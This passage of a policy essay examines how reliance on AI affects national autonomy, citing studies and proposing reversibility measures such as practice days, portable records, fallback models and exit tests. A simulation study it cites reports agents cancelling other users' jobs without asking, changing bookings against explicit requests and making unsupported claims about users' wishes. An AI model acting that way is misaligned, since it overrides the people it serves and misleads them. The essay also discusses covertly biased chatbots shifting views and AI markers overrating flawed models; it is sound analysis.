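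Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public questions while an assistant offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says the questions included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to one person in eight moving from one end of the scale to the other. Attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warning people about the bias made little difference.

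Party loyalty may not protect people much from a biased chatbot's influence. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics and the division of a public budget with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. Those who used a biased chatbot shifted their opinions and budgets towards its side, whichever party they supported.

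The assistants in these studies were deliberately biased, and commercial ones are probably less so. Participants might also have returned to their old views within a week. Outside a laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and opponents. An assistant that agrees with its user, as some did in AlgorithmWatch's tests, would reinforce the differences between people instead of reducing them.

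Even so, this is the most direct evidence that AI could influence how a country sets its aims, which is the first part of national autonomy. It also concerns the kind of influence that Buijsman and colleagues thought hardest to reverse. Most participants in Williams-Ceci's experiments noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

### Who adds to the knowledge that everyone shares

A programmer who solves a difficult problem can explain the solution on a public forum, where thousands of others can use it. She has less reason to learn or write anything if an AI assistant solves the problem for her in private. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens if everybody relies on AI in this way.

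The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to understand shares and bonds in general but also how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both at once, mainly because they want the specific part. The general part is a by-product that benefits others, so people produce less of it than would be best for society. In the basic model, AI gives advice only about the specific part, and this advice is useless to someone with no general knowledge.

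General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In simplified form, the next generation's stock is

1 / [1/(K + N) + D],

where K is the present stock, N is what people add to it and D is how fast the world changes. Suppose D is 0.1. A stock of 5 stays at 5 if each generation adds 5. If people stop adding to it, it falls to about 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

The decline can reinforce itself, because people gain less from learning about their own situation when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. How far it goes depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for learning. The critical value is an elasticity of four, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. If people respond less strongly than that, better AI advice reduces general knowledge, but it still settles at a stable positive level, whatever level it starts from. If they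 respond more strongly, general knowledge falls towards zero in societies that start with too little of it, and in every society once the advice is precise enough.

Improving AI advice therefore helps up to a point and then does harm. For very large communities in which people respond strongly to the reward, the model implies that the most beneficial level of precision is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. That would leave regulators little room for error, especially since they would not know either level.

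Whether general knowledge collapses completely depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects, among other things, that nobody has measured the crucial elasticity and that the basic model does not let AI produce general knowledge. An elasticity above four seems high for professions with compulsory exams, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that such standards make effort less responsive. AI also now contributes general knowledge in mathematics, where OpenAI used many agents to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to allow for such contributions, and in that version knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. The extension fits pension policy better than mathematics, because forecasts are harder to check than proofs.

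In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model replaces each generation all at once. In real societies, older people live alongside younger ones and can teach them, which might keep knowledge from collapsing.

The best-known evidence for the basic mechanism is a 25% fall in posting on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. Some of the missing posts may have been routine questions that added little, so the loss of knowledge was probably smaller than the fall in posting.

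Acemoglu and colleagues show that regulators could in theory prevent collapse by making AI advice less precise. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and a country that tried it alone would give its citizens a good reason to use foreign assistants. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, without requiring worse AI.

A country may also lose local knowledge if everyone learns from one global system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a separate model, that replacing specialised local sources with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. For a small country, that subject might be its own land law or fisheries, where a global model has little data to learn from.

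### When a shared system helps a group

Sharing an AI system can improve a group's decisions if its main problem is disagreement or coordination. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Each person wrote down an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selected the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

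Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better. Agreement also doesn't make a statement accurate. Whoever controls such a mediator can influence what a group agrees to, much as the Ming secretaries who drafted the emperor's replies could influence his decisions.

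Shared AI can also help when people compete for something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everybody with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

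The separate agents failed in several ways. In the largest teams, most of them never acted. Agents running on some other models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. In another setting, where agents placed a group order or booking, some changed it against a user's explicit request, and some made unsupported claims about what people wanted.

Simple rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and then rebook the people they had displaced. The coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases and the separate agents in 71%. The researchers then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on what other callers said and finish the task before ending the call. With these rules, the separate agents succeeded in 95% of cases. Separate agents can therefore do well if they follow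 common procedures, much as separate ministries can.

These results are consistent with the committee example because the two concern different problems. Independent views help five officials judge whether a forecast is right, while five ministries dividing one budget benefit from somebody who can see all the requests. Shared AI is therefore likely to help a country most in carrying out its decisions.

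Even there, a central agent could end up deciding more than its users intended. The researchers assigned values to the jobs and used them to score each outcome, and the agents had to infer priorities from the users' requests. In a government, whether to put a hospital before a railway is a political choice. An agent that inferred the answer from the urgency of each ministry's request would be setting the government's aims as well as carrying them out.

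### Who would catch a shared mistake

To revise its policies well, a country needs reviewers who do not rely on the same source as the people who wrote them. Suppose a ministry prepares a forecast with one model and the national audit office checks it with another. The models Kohli tested were wrong on about 32% of questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At those rates, the second model would also be wrong on about 59% of the questions that the first got wrong. If the two gave different wrong answers, the disagreement would at least prompt somebody to investigate, but Kim's results suggest that their wrong answers would often match.

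Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's work. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct answers. An audit office that relied on such a marker could wrongly report that the government's AI was performing well, because the marker would count any mistakes the two systems shared as correct.

Shared reliance also makes it harder to hold officials to account. If three officials support a policy and two object, a parliamentary inquiry can later ask what the two had seen and why the others ignored them. If all five followed one assistant, each can truthfully say that every colleague reached the same conclusion. Officials who follow a system can already blame it for their mistakes, as Niu identified. Their colleagues' agreement may protect a careless official even better than the assistant's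 advice alone, because it looks like independent confirmation even though it came from the assistant.

Governments can also find their mistakes by comparing themselves with other countries, since they can see when a neighbour chose differently and did better. If many governments took the same advice from the same few models, they would have fewer differences to learn from.

Much therefore depends on whether junior staff learn to check the AI's work. A second experiment by He and colleagues, with 240 other trainees, offers some encouragement. Trainees who had AI help with their first 15 scans did better on the next 15 without it than those who had never had help, and they had fewer mistakes in common. Importantly, they had to make every diagnosis themselves, unlike a recruit who only tidies up AI drafts.

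The first experiment also gives some reason for caution about teaching a whole cohort from one source. Trainees who studied examples marked up by the software and then worked alone were individually more accurate than those taught without it. But their committees fell 6.4 percentage points short of what independent judgement would have achieved, compared with 5.1 points for committees of trainees with no AI help. Both experiments were short, so they don't show how a recruit would develop over several years in a ministry.

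Recruits also learn from experienced colleagues, as Robbins assumes in objecting to the collapse model. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by Enrique Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks disrupt this teaching, because novices and experts no longer work together. In a ministry, an older forecaster may know which of the assistant's assumptions to distrust, but the ministry will lose that knowledge when she leaves if no junior colleague has worked with her.

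## How institutions can keep their reliance reversible

Institutions can do a lot to keep their reliance on AI reversible, but each measure addresses only one or two of the three dependences. The evidence is best for the measures that protect skill, though most of it comes from cockpits, classrooms and online experiments rather than ministries.

### Practising without AI

In January 2013 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, warned that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when their workload was low. A ministry could similarly help its forecasters keep their skills by asking them to build a forecast without AI one day a month.

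What people practise matters as much as how often. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that officials should spend their practice days choosing methods and looking for faults rather than polishing sentences.

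In the earlier illustration, a year's work is worth 100 with AI and 80 without it, so giving up AI on one day in twenty loses the ministry a modest amount, about 1 a year. If, generously, we assume that this practice completely stops unaided ability from declining, then after five years the ministry would lose 18 less in a year without AI than it would have otherwise. As insurance against outages alone, the practice is worthwhile only if the ministry expects to be without AI for about 20 days or more in an average year, which seems unlikely.

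That makes it hard to justify practice days for everyone on these grounds. They are much easier to justify for the few officials whose work would matter most in a crisis, and for those who check AI output every day, because they need the same knowledge to spot its mistakes.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

A ministry can also let officials practise working unaided as part of their ordinary work. Its software could hide the assistant's recommendation until the official has written down her own, with her main reason and how confident she is. This protects her ability to work without the assistant and reduces automation bias. It also records what she thought before she saw the AI's answer. Outsiders lack such a record when they try to judge a chatbot's influence on a minister.

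Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of design in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a ministry that let staff choose their own settings would probably lose the benefit.

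People also tend to stick with an answer they have committed to, even when the AI is right. The *Beyond AI advice* experiments avoided this by letting a second person settle disagreements, though that person also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. If the rates in those experiments held for a question with two possible answers, the second person would do better than the first whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of disagreements. A ministry with a good AI assistant should therefore keep the unaided first judgement but let a colleague decide between it and the AI's. This takes more staff time, so it suits advice on a major policy better than routine letters.

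### Giving hints instead of answers

An assistant that gives hints mainly helps recruits who might otherwise never learn the work. Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkish schools is the best evidence for this approach. The researchers gave their tutoring version of GPT-4 the solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes and how to respond to them. They told it not to reveal the answer.

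Students with the tutor did 127% better on practice problems than students without AI, a much larger gain than the unrestricted version produced. On the later exam without AI, they did about as well as students who had never had AI, so the hints did not measurably improve what they could do alone.

The tutor is difficult to copy in a ministry because nobody can give it the solution to a new policy problem. A recruit with a deadline can also open an ordinary assistant in another browser tab. Hints are more practical when recruits train on past cases. For example, recruits could forecast pension spending from the data available in 2015, using a tutor that has been given the actual outcomes and the mistakes forecasters made at the time. The main difficulty is that experienced officials need time to prepare each case, but this work also records what they know before they retire.

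### Records that can move to another supplier

Portable records make it easier for an institution to switch AI tools. A ministry needs to be able to export its prompts, its agents' instructions and the assistant's memory, and to keep its own set of test questions for judging a replacement. Brcic recommends that governments require complete portability of AI memory and thinks they could do so within a year. He also warns that suppliers might leave a small market rather than comply, so small countries would need to act together.

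Nobody has tested a portability rule for AI memory, but one has worked for toll-free phone numbers. Before 1993, American businesses that changed telephone company lost their toll-free numbers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its prices on some business contracts once customers could take their numbers with them. But a phone number works equally well with any company, whereas a new AI assistant may make poor use of notes that another one wrote.

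The EU's Data Act already gives customers of cloud services, including online software, the right to switch providers. Its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. Providers can still pass on the cost of a switch to customers, but from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for switching at all.

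The right covers data that customers supply or generate through their use of a service, but excludes the provider's trade secrets. A ministry could therefore probably take its documents and conversations, but not a model the supplier had adapted for it. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed exempting many custom-built services under older contracts from most of the switching rules, even though these are likely to be among the hardest services to leave.

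### Contracts with more than one supplier

A second supplier helps most if staff already use it. Chatham House warns that lock-in can build up unnoticed through proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff who know only one system. It recommends setting money aside and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance. A ministry that sends a tenth of its daily work to a second assistant will discover most of these problems while it can still use its first assistant.

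*Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a team that relied almost entirely on Fable 5 for coding and moved to OpenAI's Codex within hours of the June withdrawal. A small software team can switch that quickly without much preparation, but the Pentagon could not.

Suppose a contract with a second AI supplier costs a ministry an extra £500,000 a year in lost discounts and duplicate security reviews. If the contract shortens a forced switch from seven months to one, and each month of disruption costs £2 million, it saves £12 million per switch. The contract is then worth having if the ministry expects more than one forced switch every 24 years. It protects against a foreign government's order only if that government has no power over the second supplier.

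### A fallback model and a notice period

An open-weight model on a ministry's own machines is the most direct protection against a foreign cut-off. The ministry downloads the model, connects it to its documents, and regularly runs real work through it. Without that regular use, staff may discover in an emergency that the model cannot read the ministry's files or that nobody remembers how to start it.

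The price of a fallback model depends mostly on how much work it has to handle. Suppose 10,000 officials at a ministry each send 20 requests in an eight-hour day, or about seven requests a second in total. If one server costs £300,000 and handles one request a second, the ministry needs seven servers, which cost £2.1 million. If the fallback handles only urgent work, and that is a tenth of the total, one server is enough. Either way, the ministry also has to pay engineers and replace the model as it ages.

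Hua's study of the June withdrawal offers some indirect support, because programmers coped well with the next-best model. But they moved to another American model that its developer was still running, and a government's own fallback might be considerably weaker.

The fallback also needs to be hosted at a different site from the main system. Thoughtworks points out that a domestically trained and hosted model can still go down. In September 2025, a fire at a government-owned data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out more than 600 public systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup.

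A notice period in the contract is cheaper but protects against less. It can stop a supplier from retiring a model or changing its terms before the customer has prepared. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That is plenty for someone who uses a chatbot but far less than the Pentagon needed. No supplier can promise to keep serving a customer after the supplier's own government has forbidden it, as happened in June. A ministry should therefore negotiate long notice periods for commercial decisions and rely on its fallback for political ones.

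### The EU's proposed cloud law

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would use public purchasing to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It says three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance for cloud services. Within a year of the law entering into force, each government would identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice and critical infrastructure. It would decide whether each activity needed level 2, 3 or 4, and repeat the exercise at least every two years. Independent auditors would check the services that claimed those levels. Other public bodies would need only level 1.

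If an assessment required a different service, the government would have at most 12 months to move to it. This deadline is the part of the proposal most relevant to reversibility, because it would force some ministries to find out whether they can leave a supplier. But public buyers could claim an exception if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. A deeply locked-in ministry might find the cost exception the easiest to justify.

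The other provisions on reversibility are weak. Governments would have to consider using several suppliers, but could decide against it. They would also have to encourage public bodies to use open-source software, without requiring it. The assessments would have to cover the sensitivity of data, unlawful foreign access and possible disruption, but not whether staff could do the work without the service.

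*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a report co-written by Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues that the law would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1 and avoid the detailed risk assessment, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign" clouds that involve American companies. The report recommends making the use of several suppliers the default and turning the encouragement of open source into a rule.

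Even a stricter law would leave much of the dependence on foreign models in place. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the Commission now favours industrial uses of AI over developing highly capable models of its own. A European cloud would prevent some foreign parties from accessing a ministry's data, but the ministry might still use a foreign model to process that data.

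The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal at the beginning of December 2026. heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported on 24 November that the draft position of the European Parliament's lead negotiators had appeared, some days late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Connect Europe, which represents network operators, likes the direction of Parliament's draft but is wary of extending mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

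The law would take effect slowly even if it passed without trouble. If it entered into force in January 2028, governments would have until January 2029 to finish their first assessments, and some ministries would not have to complete a move until 2030.

### What an exit test would involve

An exit test is a planned period in which an institution switches off its AI and measures what happens. The results depend on what staff can still use during the test.

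| What staff lose | What they can still use | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Their usual assistant | Any other approved assistant | Tool lock-in |
| All foreign-supplied AI | The fallback on the ministry's own machines | Foreign-supply dependence |
| All AI | Ordinary software and colleagues | Unaided ability |

Suppose a pensions ministry wants to run the third version. It chooses 300 officials who do similar work and records their output and errors for a month. It then randomly assigns half of them to work without AI for ten working days, while the others carry on as usual. Reviewers check a sample of the work for mistakes without knowing which group produced it. A much smaller test could easily mislead. If officials' output typically varies by 30% around the average, the ministry needs about 140 people in each group to detect a 10% difference reliably.

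Suppose the group without AI produces 60% of its normal output for two days, 75% for the next three and 85% in the second week, while the other group stays at 100%. Errors rise from four to six per hundred pieces of work. If the ministry had decided in advance that it could manage on 80%, its recovery time is five days. The ministry loses about 345 working days of output to the test, roughly a year and a half of one official's time. Brcic suggests similar measures for a change of assistant, based on the productivity lost and the time people take to perform equally well on the new one.

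The ministry would need to stop people from getting round the test. Many officials already use AI tools that their employers have not approved, and some of the test group would probably use these on their phones. Others might postpone the hardest work until the assistant came back, as the developers in METR's study held back tasks. Managers should therefore assign the work themselves and check for a backlog afterwards.

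A single test cannot show whether people are losing skill, and a larger fall in output the next year may only mean the assistant has improved. The ministry should set tasks of equal difficulty every year and compare the unaided scores directly. It should also report recruits' scores separately, because a few experienced officials could keep the average up until they retired.

No government appears to have published the results of a test like this. The Pentagon did remove Claude, but it published no figures on output or errors and let staff use other models. EU financial regulation offers a closer precedent. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently. But a bank can meet that requirement by showing that it can switch suppliers,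 without finding out whether its staff can work unaided.

### Why reserves get cut, and how some survive

The main objection to all these measures is that reserves cost money every year and seem useless until an emergency, so governments cut them. In 2006, for example, California began building a medical reserve that included three mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and 50 million masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying to maintain the reserve, which saved less than $6 million a year. Nine years later, the state was short of masks and ventilators in the Covid-19 pandemic.

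A ministry's reserve of skill would be even easier to cut than a warehouse, because practice days can lapse in a busy month without anyone making the kind of decision that closing a warehouse requires.

Some countries maintain reserves for decades, usually because they have taken the decision out of the annual budget. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports, and the agency checks whether they comply. Finland pays for emergency supplies from a fund outside the state budget, financed by a levy on energy. Similarly, regulators require regular checks of pilots' flying, so airlines can't drop training in a bad year.

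Governments could copy these arrangements. A parliament could require each critical office to reach 80% of its normal output within five days of losing AI, and have the national audit office test whether it can. Without such a test, a legal minimum would mean little, because inspectors can't measure a ministry's skill the way they measure the oil in a tank. Managers might still prepare only their best people for the test, which is a reason for auditors to choose the participants.

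The comparison with oil also overstates the cost of maintaining skill, because a forecaster who stays in practice is useful before any crisis. If she finds one mistake that would have cost the pension system £10 million, the saving would cover many days of practice.
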